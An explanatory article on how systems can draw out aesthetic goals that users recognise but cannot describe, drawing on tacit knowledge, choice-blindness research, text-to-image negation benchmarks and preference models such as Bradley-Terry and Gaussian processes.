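# Eliciting aesthetic intent that users cannot put into words

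## What does it mean to want a look or a tone you cannot describe?

Tacit aesthetic intent is a goal for how something should look, sound or read that a person can recognise but not adequately describe. Designers have long encountered it in their clients. Computer scientists now study it too, because image and text generators take most of their instructions in words, which makes them hard to direct for people who cannot describe what they want.

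Suppose a café owner wants a poster for her window. She asks an image generator for something warm and inviting, gets a steaming cup on a wooden table, and rejects it. She rejects the next eleven drafts too. When a friend asks what is wrong with them, she can say only that they are "not right yet". But if the friend puts two drafts side by side, she can usually point to the one that is closer to what she wants, and she is fairly sure she would recognize the right poster if she saw it.

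### Recognising without describing

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard account of this gap. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." These are usually called tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is one of his examples. Recognizing a face is closer to the poster example. Any description we give of a friend will fit millions of other people, yet we could pick the friend out from all of them at a glance.

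Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of things. When we look at a face, we attend to the face and rely on the eyes, lips and chin to see it. We can report what we attend to. We know what we rely on only through its contribution to the whole, and it stops contributing if we turn our attention to it. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will notice the word lose its meaning. On this account, the café owner sees whether a poster looks like her café. The letter spacing and background tint both affect that judgment, but she has no separate view of either.

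The British police of Polanyi's day kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness chose the eyes, lips and chins that best matched the face he remembered. Choosing is easier for a witness than describing. But the police used the assembled picture only as one clue among others, which suggests that parts chosen one at a time may not add up to the right whole. The kind of image also matters. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the atomic bomb project, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

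Polanyi saw that if I explain a word by pointing at examples, you still have to work out what the examples have in common. Similarly, when an owner holds up a poster she likes, a designer or a program has to guess which of its features she meant.

Tacit knowledge is a matter of degree, because people can turn their attention to the particulars and name some of them. Studies of movement can likewise identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though Polanyi thought such analysis was always incomplete. The comparison with faces is also limited, because the witness has seen the criminal, whereas the café owner has never seen her poster and may not yet have anything in mind for a draft to match.

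### The same complaint in software

Software engineers faced this problem decades before image generators existed. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, Boehm (1988) described users who cannot specify what they want and say only, "I'll know it when I see it." For them he recommended evolutionary development, in which users get a small working system early and developers choose what to build next based on the users' experience with it. In *Spiral Development*, Boehm (2000) used the abbreviation IKIWISI for the phrase and treated it as the normal answer when developers ask users what screen layout they need. He recommended building prototypes while writing the requirements instead of afterwards.

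One of his cases shows that stated wishes can be as misleading as missing ones. In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer wrote a response time of under one second into a contract, based largely on surveys of user needs. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customised design could meet it, at an estimated cost of nearly $100 million. A prototype then showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time, and a system with that response time would cost $30 million. The users had been able to say what they wanted, but they had nothing to react to when they answered the surveys.

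Prototyping was never a complete answer, and Boehm had already warned that evolutionary development is hard to tell apart from the old habit of writing some code and then fixing it. The textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping*, from *Software Requirements*, describes the result, in which developers guess and users tell them, "Nope, that's not right; try again." The café owner spent her afternoon the same way, except that her drafts take seconds where a prototype took weeks. Quick drafts make trial and error practical, but they don't by themselves make the twelfth draft better than the first.

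### Models, prompts and reward models

The generator in her case is a text-to-image model, a program that produces pictures from written requests. As *Brief2Design* (2026) explains, such models learn from very large collections which words go with which images. Most start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so the same request can give a different picture each time. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text a user gives either kind of model is the prompt. A poster needs a typeface even if the prompt doesn't name one, and whatever the model produces for a detail the prompt leaves open is its default.

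A reward model scores the pictures or text that a generator produces. Typically, people choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. Developers can then use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the generator to produce outputs that score well.

### Four reasons for "not right yet"

At least four different failures could lie behind the owner's complaint, and each needs its own repair.

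A user may lack the vocabulary to describe what she wants. Perhaps the letters stand too close together, a problem any typographer could name and correct, but she only knows that something bothers her. A system can help her find the word by showing labelled examples or a short list of terms to try. Interviews with eight artists and hobbyists in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) found persistent confusion over the terminology of image tools, and some participants avoided tutorials because of it. Professionals can have trouble with terms too. For a designer, a "variation" is a deliberate step in exploring an idea, but Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) point out in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* that a generator's "variation" is often just the result of different random noise, so a designer who knows the terms of the trade may still not know what the tool will do with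 them.

Sometimes users have a word for what they want, but it is too coarse to identify one design. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a checkout page that should look "trustworthy". Everybody understands the word, but it could mean blue, a traditional serif typeface or more white space. Similarly, a "warm" poster could have orange light, hand-drawn letters or rough paper, and its owner may want only one of the three.

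People who can't describe the look or tone they want don't always try to say what is wrong with a draft. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) studied users who made three-dimensional environments from text. The users found themes and moods easy to express, but left layout and scale mostly unstated. When the layout disappointed them, they typically revised what they had words for, by adding objects or changing the atmosphere or time of day. Even a mood word that comes easily can settle very little, as with "trustworthy". Where words are too coarse, adding more will help only slowly, and it is better to let the person choose between drafts, bring a picture, or change the draft directly.

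The third possibility is that her words were fine and the model got them wrong. She asks for a poster with no coffee cup, and a cup appears. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave six models pairs of prompts, one asking for something and the other excluding it, and used automatic checkers to measure how much the exclusion reduced the thing's presence. A model that always followed both prompts would score near 1. The three models with freely downloadable weights scored no more than 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. These scores overstate the problem, because a model also scores low if it barely draws the thing when asked for it. Better evidence of the failure is that the thing appeared under both prompts in 8 to 19 percent of the pairs.

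*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) made a tighter comparison by matching prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear in both cases. Nine of eleven models did worse on the negated version. Accuracy on colour dropped from 85.0 to 31.3 percent, while accuracy on whether one object stood near another hardly changed.

Newer models have closed part of this gap. In *LogicVal* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-Image perfectly met most simple constraints on objects and numbers, and negation no longer made every task harder. But it and GPT-Image-2 still failed almost completely when a condition depended on how the scene was arranged, such as a rule that every object in a certain position relative to another must have some property. *DynEval* (2026) also found current models strong on basic objects and scenes but listed counting among their hardest tasks, so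 much depends on which model the owner uses. Whatever the model, the fix is technical, either a better generator, a check of the picture against the request, or a tool to erase the cup, and asking the owner more about what she wants would only waste her time.

Finally, she may not have a goal yet, or her goal may be too vague for any poster to meet. *reComposer* (2026) reports from interviews that creators rarely begin with a fully specified visual outcome. If she has no definite goal, a system that treats her rejections as clues to one will narrow the search when she needs variety and some time to look.

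The cause is easy to get wrong because the complaint sounds the same in every case, but some rough tests can help. If a human designer can make an acceptable poster from the same prompt, the model is probably at fault. If the owner adopts a term as soon as someone offers it, she was missing a word. Consistent choices that she cannot explain suggest that the words she has are too coarse to describe what she wants. If her choices change from one hour to the next, her goal may be unformed, or the differences may be too small for her to care about. More than one of these causes can be present at once.

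Better models will remove only some of this. A generator that followed every prompt exactly would still have to choose among the thousands of posters that fit "warm and inviting". It might get better at guessing which one she wants, but guessing is a different ability from following instructions and requires information about her that the prompt does not contain.

### Intent, taste and quality

Intent applies to one piece of work, so it can differ from a person's lasting taste. The owner may usually like plain black-and-white design and still want a loud, crowded poster for a children's breakfast. A system that had correctly learned her taste from her past choices would use it to make the wrong poster. Intent also differs from general quality. A draft can be well composed and cleanly lettered, appeal to nearly everyone who sees it, and still not be what she wanted.

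*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much professional designers agree when they judge design. Ten designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and similar work from four image models. The prompts separated three things that people usually mix together, namely the purpose and audience of the piece, a literal description of its contents, and its style. One group judged the work against the purpose and the literal description, the other against the purpose and the style. On all nine criteria the designers agreed more than random raters would, but only about as much as people agree about sushi or films, and much less than they agree about the quality of photographic images. The designers agreed more about typography and spatial accuracy than about colour harmony.

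Some posters are therefore better than others, but that leaves a lot undecided. The rest is not all personal taste, since some of it will be noise in the ratings. The designers were also judging other people's briefs and didn't want the poster themselves, so the study provides little evidence about intent in the café owner's sense.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the public data used to train reward models comes mostly from photo-style images, with a single overall verdict for each comparison. None of the nine ready-made judges and scorers they tested reached an average agreement above 0.55 with the majority of the designers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A small model they trained on the designers' rankings reached 0.611, compared with 0.741 for a single designer. A high score from an ordinary reward model is therefore weak evidence that designers would prefer a poster, and even weaker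 evidence that this owner would.

### What practitioners mean by intent

People who design for a living use the word "intent" more broadly. For *Towards Decoding Design Intent*, Luz, Grandi and colleagues (2026) asked ten creative practitioners, among them an architect, a script writer, a video game artist and a magazine designer, to walk through a finished project. They define design intent as a collection of practitioner-driven design knowledge about the thing being made. This knowledge explains the piece, including the reasons for its decisions and the requirements it must meet, and reflects the maker's goals and point of view. The look of the piece is only one way to convey intent, along with how it behaves, how its parts fit together and what an audience experiences.

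The participants' own definitions were less uniform. Some equated intent with a goal, others with requirements. The architect spoke of "one strong concept that everything else hangs from", and the script writer described a through-line that survived while everything around it changed. The game artist found it hard to convey to an animator what he had in mind for a character, and a 3D artist who tried to recreate his own old effects found that the new versions never looked quite as good. If intent is lost between colleagues with years of training, or when an artist recreates his own work, an owner typing one line of text should expect to lose more.

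The evidence is limited because the interviews date from autumn 2022, before generative tools were common in this work, and people chose projects they were proud of. All ten were also makers, while the café owner is a client. Still, the game artist's project helps explain how intent can stay constant and yet develop. He began with little more than an evil character who "looks like a boss". He came up with the tuxedo-like armour, the oversized head and the tears on defeat as he worked. His concept stayed the same while he found the look. The café owner may be in the same position, sure that the poster should feel like her place but with nothing decided about how it will look.

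## Is the goal already there before the person sees any options?

A café owner who rejects twelve posters in a row seems to be comparing them with something. She may have had it in mind before she saw the first draft, in which case a system only has to uncover it. Or she may be working out what she wants by looking at the drafts, in which case there was nothing to uncover when she began. Psychologists have debated these two possibilities for decades, mostly with experiments on bets, jam and photographs of faces. Designers have a similar debate.

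### Uncovered or built

On the discovery account, the goal exists before the person sees any options, and each choice reveals a little of it. The goal doesn't have to be a finished picture in her head. She may have a settled way of judging posters she has never seen, just as someone can taste that a soup needs salt without having imagined the soup. Quick verdicts fit this account, and so do choices she repeats but can't explain.

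Inconsistent choices do not refute the idea that the goal is already there, because a person with settled preferences can still misjudge a draft or press the wrong button. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that stable preferences can even produce what looks like a change in taste. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two that they ranked closely, and rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Psychologists had long believed that this happens because choosing a thing makes people like it more. Chen and Risen had some people give both ratings before choosing, and the ratings moved apart in the same way, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) describe in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Stable preferences would produce this pattern if each rating captured them with some error. Someone who prefers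 a painting will tend to choose it, and will also tend to raise its score if her first rating was too low.

The construction account starts from cases where the way of asking changes the answer. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If each bet had a single value in a person's mind, their choices and prices should have agreed. Slovic and others came to think that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of people who judge AI-written answers, describes preferences as "assembled during elicitation rather than retrieved from a stable mental store", where elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone wants by giving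 them options or asking them questions.

Sometimes an option's position is enough to sway people's choices. Wu recalls an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Using identical pairs limits what the experiment shows, since even people with settled preferences had no real difference to judge, but an owner choosing between two nearly identical background tints has little more to go on.

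Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals think, described a more sensible way to construct a goal. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he followed an architecture student, Petra, who was designing a school. She found her six classrooms too small to do much with, so she redrew them as larger L-shaped groups. She then saw that this layout brought neighbouring grades together and gave them a kind of home base, which suited her ideas about teaching. Schön and Glenn Wiggins later described designing as a cycle of seeing, changing and seeing again. Each change has consequences that the designer did not plan, and she may adopt some of them as aims.

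A defender of the discovery account could reply that Petra's ideas about teaching came first and only the layout was new. That may well be right, and the video game artist from the interviews on design intent worked similarly, starting with a fixed concept and finding the look as he went. But a system that asked Petra for her ideal floor plan at the start would have got the six small classrooms.

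Petra changed her mind because she learned something from a drawing, whereas the people choosing stockings were responding to where the stockings happened to be placed. Both preferences formed while people were looking at the options, but a design tool should encourage learning like Petra's and protect its users from the effects of position.

### The poster experiment

In one experiment on this question, reported in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 students at the University of Virginia, one student at a time. Two posters were reproductions of paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and had scored well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had scored much worse. They were a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats, one captioned "Gimme a Break".

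About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the controls wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw away the written reasons, and every student then rated the posters in private. Each student then learned, to her surprise, that she could take one of the posters home. The experimenter left the room while the student chose, and the posters were rolled up in bins with only their blank sides showing, so nobody had to choose a poster to impress anyone.

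Twenty of the 21 controls (95 percent) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 students who had written reasons (64 percent). On a nine-point scale, the students who had written reasons had also rated the Monet lower than the controls did (6.59 versus 7.48) and the balloon cartoon higher (6.17 versus 3.88).

Another experimenter telephoned the students and reached 40 of them, on average 25 days after the session. Eight early participants waited about six months, but the result holds without them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what price they would want for it. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the controls scored 0.26 and the students who had written reasons scored −0.26. Both groups had given high ratings to the posters they went on to choose, so the difference arose later.

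Wilson and colleagues attribute this to people often not knowing what causes their reaction to a picture. When people look for reasons, they find ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone may love a Monet haystack but be able to say only that the colours are a little dull and that haystacks are boring. If she believes these reasons, she will give weight to features that had hardly mattered to her before. A few weeks later, when the poster she chose is on her wall and she has forgotten the reasons, she goes back to her usual way of looking at pictures.

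The written reasons fit this explanation. Students gave about twice as many reasons to like each humorous poster as to dislike it (1.95 against 0.92), although the controls did not like those posters much. The attitude implied by a student's reasons also correlated strongly with her later ratings (0.93 on average).

The last step, the return of the earlier liking, has less support. Nobody measured what the students thought of the posters before they wrote anything, so Wilson and colleagues inferred their earlier liking from the controls. If the explanation is right, the regret should occur mainly among students whose reasons led them to take a humorous poster. Those students were the least satisfied, but the experimenter had reached only six of them. Students who wrote reasons and still took a painting were also slightly less satisfied than average, and the analysis did not establish that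 the effect depended on the kind of poster they took.

Knowledge of art seemed to offer some protection. Wilson and colleagues divided the students by how many art courses they had taken. Among those with few courses, writing reasons lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among those with more courses, the ratings changed much less. Of the students who had written reasons, the less trained were also less satisfied later (−0.54, compared with −0.02 for the better trained). The standard test for whether training altered the effect on satisfaction was not significant (p = 0.14). A planned comparison was significant, but it tested only whether the less trained students who had written reasons differed from everybody else. Art training also made no measurable difference to which poster people took. If the protection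 is real, asking for reasons is most likely to mislead the people who most need help describing a look.

All 43 students were women, partly because women were easier to recruit and partly to avoid sex differences in taste for posters. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was small and came from one university.

Related studies lend the mechanism some support. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students compare brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. They found the same with 243 students choosing college courses. Expert ratings are a doubtful standard for anyone's taste in jam, however, and the poster experiment improved on this by asking the students themselves whether they were happy. Yamada ran an experiment with an abstract and a representational painting, reported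 in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. People who had to explain their dislike found this easier for the representational painting, and then turned against it. Being easy to talk about can therefore make a picture less appealing as well as more appealing. None of these studies repeats the poster experiment, and its result about satisfaction weeks later still needs a larger test.

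These findings are not a reason to stop people from reflecting. Wilson and colleagues point to other studies in which people concentrated on a feeling without trying to explain it, and their attitudes didn't change. Giving reasons is also less risky for simple things, since most people can probably say correctly why they like a can opener.

If the old liking did come back, a general way of judging pictures survived the few minutes of writing. That favours the discovery account, but a general way of judging pictures is closer to taste than to intent. No student had come to the laboratory wanting a particular poster for a particular wall. The experiment also belongs to the literature on construction, because a short writing exercise changed what roughly three in ten of the students took home. Lichtenstein and Slovic reprinted the paper by Wilson and colleagues in their collection *The Construction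 of Preference*.

### Explaining a choice you did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University went further in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) and secretly reversed people's choices. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People objected at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Even counting later remarks and a final interview, they detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

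Some people justified the choice by features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed someone solemn, so they still remembered something about the face they had picked. Independent raters found explanations of real and swapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person has given the real reason for her choice.

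The 2013 study tested whether the false feedback had lasting effects. Forty people chose between faces, and the experimenters swapped three of each person's choices. Later the participants saw all the pairs again, without swaps. They chose the same face as before in 93.3 percent of normal pairs, but in only 56.6 percent of pairs that had been swapped. When they had missed the swap, they did so only 43.8 percent of the time, so more often than not they picked the face they had first rejected. They also rated the rejected faces from swapped pairs higher at the end, when they saw each face by itself.

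Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people had changed their preference simply because they had looked at the rejected face for longer. In this experiment, some people held a rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it. They kept to their original choice 78.3 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for people who had been through a swap. Each condition had only twenty people, but the result suggests that believing you chose something matters more than looking at it. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here either, because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse.

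The 93.3 percent consistency on normal pairs suggests that people have settled preferences, although they may partly have remembered what they chose a few minutes earlier. The drop after a swap suggests that people construct preferences as they choose. A defender of fixed preferences can't easily explain the drop by saying that these people never had any preference between the faces, because they chose consistently on the normal pairs. Johansson and colleagues concluded that "every preference we measure might change as an outcome of us measuring it".

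### Noticing without objecting

People may notice much more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran two computer experiments with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. They got usable pupil data from 56 participants. Each participant's thirty trials included eight swaps.

In the experiment with colour photographs, 41 people objected at once to 56 percent of the swaps. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped. Participants identified 84 percent of them, including 83 percent of those they had let pass. Ten people had never objected, yet on average they identified nearly seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants had assumed that they pressed the wrong key. Participants'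 pupils widened during both the swaps they reported and those they did not.

The photographs are an imperfect test of personal taste, because participants had to choose the picture they thought had scored higher in a competition. In the other experiment, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces, as at Lund, and the evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them was weaker. They objected to 60 percent of the swaps and later identified only 29 percent of the rest, though their pupils again widened during unreported swaps. People also named the swapped pairs only after learning about the trick, so some of their answers may have been guesses or reconstructions.

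It is unclear how much of the Lund result this explains. Grassi and colleagues' participants objected to more than half the swaps, whereas Johansson's objected to 13 percent. A skilled card trick may persuade people that they misremember. But Grassi and colleagues see no reason why silent noticing should happen only at computers, and add that people may be reluctant to accuse an experimenter sitting in front of them. How strongly people feel also matters. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues altered participants' answers about their attitudes in *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm* (2019). Participants corrected 58.4 percent of the alterations, and of the traits measured, only the extremity of the attitude predicted whether they would.

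In Wu's study, fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers online. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9 percent of the swaps, but 40 percent of the participants showed some awareness of the trick, and nine described it afterwards without having objected once. Wu considers it immaterial whether people missed a swap or kept quiet about it, because a company collecting such judgments would receive the same data either way. The difference matters a good deal, though, when the goal is to make a poster for one person. An owner who noticed the swap and kept quiet still knows what she wanted, so an easy way to say "that wasn't my choice" would recover it, but it wouldn't help if she hadn't noticed.

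People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and this changed their later preferences too. People seem to judge whether they got what they chose partly by the action they took.

Grassi and colleagues credit people with a good deal of self-knowledge, but this does not show that their preferences are fixed. Someone may notice the swap, decide that the other photograph is just as good, and prefer it from then on. Grassi and colleagues suspect that changes of mind, together with fading memory, explain many of the later shifts.

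### What a method can assume

Many elicitation methods give each option a hidden score, its latent utility, and infer it from the person's choices. If the scores stay the same throughout, every choice is noisy evidence of the same goal. A choice from the first minute is then as useful as one from the twentieth, contradictions average out, and the posters the system shows don't affect the goal.

If the goal forms along the way, the same arithmetic blends several goals into one. Suppose the owner picks plain, pale posters for ten rounds, then sees a crowded one with hand-drawn letters and realises her café is like that. A method that counts every round equally will offer her a compromise between the two styles. Giving more weight to recent choices lets the method follow her change of mind, but also makes it follow choices she made only because she was tired or swayed by a poster's position.

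A method can also create the preference it appears to find. If it shows her mostly pale posters after her first few picks, her choices may become more consistent simply because she has few others to choose from. A system that reports back what it has learned might also misread a choice and tell her that she prefers warm colours. The Lund experiments suggest that she may come to agree, and Grassi's suggest that she may notice the mistake without objecting. Showing her any such statement beside the poster she picked would make the error easier to catch.

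Researchers could test whether the goal exists beforehand by having the same person design a poster from different drafts on different days. The posters should be similar if she already had a goal, but should show traces of their starting drafts if she formed it as she worked. If the two posters are quite different and she is still happy with both some weeks later, she had no single goal, but both sessions served her well.

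The evidence best fits a person who starts with stable habits of judging and perhaps a few firm requirements, and who decides the rest while looking at the options. Treating her goal as fixed is a reasonable approximation during a short session, as long as the options differ in ways she has clear feelings about. It is a poor approximation at the beginning, when she has seen very little, so a system should later repeat a few of the posters she rejected early on.

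## How do choices between options reveal what someone wants?

When the café owner picks one of two posters, her choice reveals very little about what she wants. She hasn't explained what she likes about the poster, and she may dislike both. A series of choices can still reveal a lot, because some goals would make those choices much more likely than others. Most methods use the choices to estimate a hidden score for each poster, called its latent utility.

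### Why comparing is easier than scoring

The owner could instead mark every poster out of ten, but then she would have to keep her scale consistent. If she gives the first good poster a 9, she has little room to score a much better one higher. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that such scales vary between people, and for the same person from one day to the next, even after careful training. Comparative feedback needs no scale because she only has to choose the better option.

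Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against pairwise comparison on seven tasks, with 100 online workers for each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. On all five tasks with a correct answer, these converted comparisons were wrong more often than the direct ones. For distances, the error rates were 46 percent for converted comparisons and 17 percent for direct ones. The task closest to taste was judging advertising taglines, which has no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead. The rates for that task were much closer, at 31 percent for converted comparisons and 29 percent for direct ones.

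Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, came closer to the owner's situation. They had 600 people judge ten best-selling posters of paintings in three ways: by giving one to five stars, by giving any positive whole number, and by choosing between the posters in every possible pair. Each person then saw the three resulting rankings, without knowing which was which, and said which best reflected their preferences. Leaving out ties, 243 people favoured the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. People tended to favour whichever method they had used last, but pairs were the most popular in all six orders of the methods. The comparison slightly favoured pairs, since ten posters make 45 pairs while the other methods took only ten answers each, and five stars can't separate ten posters without ties.

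Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these problems in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them, with the same five experts covering each type of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697). The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments, and it tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. This suggests that ratings add noise of their own, although agreement between experts doesn't show how well either method captures one person's wishes.

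Ratings have advantages too. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where the error in comparisons is low enough to make up for that. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and studies how to combine a simple thumbs up or down with comparisons. Ratings can also show whether an option is any good, whereas the owner's choice between two awful posters looks the same as her choice between two excellent ones. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings from comparisons but set the scale using the ratings on which experts agreed.

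### From hidden scores to choices

People don't always choose the same way twice, and in 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone based a method of measurement on this inconsistency. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that a sample of handwriting makes a slightly better or worse impression each time someone looks at it, and that the person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The more nearly equal two samples are, the more often their order will flip, so how often someone prefers one sample shows how far apart the two are.

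In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, every option's impressions vary by the same amount, σ, around its usual score, f. The chance of choosing A over B is then

Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 is there because both impressions fluctuate.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B)))).

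If two options have equal scores, the chance of choosing either one is 50 percent. If the scores differ by 1, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option is about 73 percent. It rises to about 88 percent for a difference of 2 and 95 percent for a difference of 3. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's model.

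In both models, only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is the mathematical reason choices alone can't show whether the owner likes any of the posters.

The Bradley-Terry model also determines the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If the odds are 2 to 1 that she prefers A to B, and 3 to 1 that she prefers B to C, they must be 6 to 1 that she prefers A to C. A system can therefore rank many posters without showing her every pair.

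With more than two options, the usual formula is the softmax, which divides exp(f) for each option by the sum of exp(f) across the slate, the set of options shown in one round. If four posters have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their chances of being chosen are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent. With two posters, the softmax becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. Choosing one poster from four gives the system more information than a single comparison because she has preferred it to three others.

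### Two choices by the café owner

Suppose a system considers just three styles the owner might want: a worn print that looks decades old, a clean modern design, or something hand-drawn. Before she chooses anything, the system gives the modern style a probability of 0.6, perhaps because most café posters look like that, and gives the other two 0.2 each.

The system shows a user a worn poster and a clean one, and she picks the worn one. If she wants a worn print, the chance of that choice is 0.9, which leaves some room for error. If she wants a clean design, the chance is 0.1. If she wants something hand-drawn, neither poster matches, but the worn one is a little closer, so the chance is 0.6.

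Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed choice. The results are 0.18, 0.06 and 0.12, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each by 0.36 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. Next she picks a worn poster over a hand-drawn one, and the system repeats the calculation from these new values.

| What she may want | At the start | Chance of first choice | After first choice | Chance of second choice | After second choice |
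|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn print | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Clean modern | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Hand-drawn | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

After two clicks, an unlikely style has become the clear favourite, and she hasn't had to say "worn" or "vintage". If she had picked the hand-drawn poster in the second round, that style would have led with 0.69.

The result depends on the numbers someone supplied in the third and fifth columns. If her clicks are less reliable than assumed, 0.79 is too high. The list of styles matters even more. If she wants a collage of old photographs, which isn't on the list, the three probabilities will still add up to 1, and the probability of the worn print may keep rising because it is the closest style listed.

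### Posters she has not seen

A real generator can make far more than three kinds of poster, and the owner will see only a few dozen posters. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) provides a way to predict her preferences among the rest from the choices she has made. A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function, which here gives every possible poster a score. Before she makes any choices, the only assumption is that similar posters probably have similar scores.

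Each poster first needs numbers for features such as background warmth, letter spacing and texture roughness. A formula called a kernel then converts the distance between two posters into an expected correlation between their scores. With one common kernel, the correlation is 0.61 for posters that differ by one unit on a single feature and 0.01 for those that differ by three.

Suppose the owner chooses a poster with roughness 4 over an otherwise identical one with roughness 0. The model raises its estimate for the first and lowers it for the second by the same amount. It also raises its estimate for an unseen poster with roughness 3, by about 60 percent as much. A poster with roughness 2 is halfway between the two, so its estimate doesn't change.

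With many choices, the model finds the scores that best fit them all while keeping the scores of similar posters close together. Chu and Ghahramani used Thurstone's curve for the choices and approximated the remaining uncertainty with a bell curve around the best-fitting scores. To predict a new choice, the model divides the difference between two estimated scores by a number that combines the noise in her choices with the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose one poster's estimated score is 1 higher than the other's. If the noise alone makes the divisor 1, there is an 84 percent chance that she will choose the higher-scoring poster. If uncertainty about the scores raises the divisor to 2, the chance drops to 69 percent. Scores are more uncertain for posters unlike any she has judged, so predictions about those posters stay closer to 50 percent.

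Chu and Ghahramani also let the model learn which features matter. If her choices depend heavily on texture but not on letter spacing, the model can treat posters that differ only in spacing as nearly the same. But it can learn only about features in the description. If she likes posters that look as if a friend made them, and none of the numbers in the description reflects that, her choices will look like noise.

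### Choosing what to show next

Once the model has an estimated score for every possible poster, exploiting means showing her the one with the highest estimate, and exploring means showing her one from a region where the estimates are very uncertain. After three or four choices, the poster with the highest estimate is probably close to something she has already seen, and much better posters may lie in those uncertain regions. An acquisition rule determines which poster to show next by giving every candidate a value that depends on both its estimated score and the uncertainty around it.

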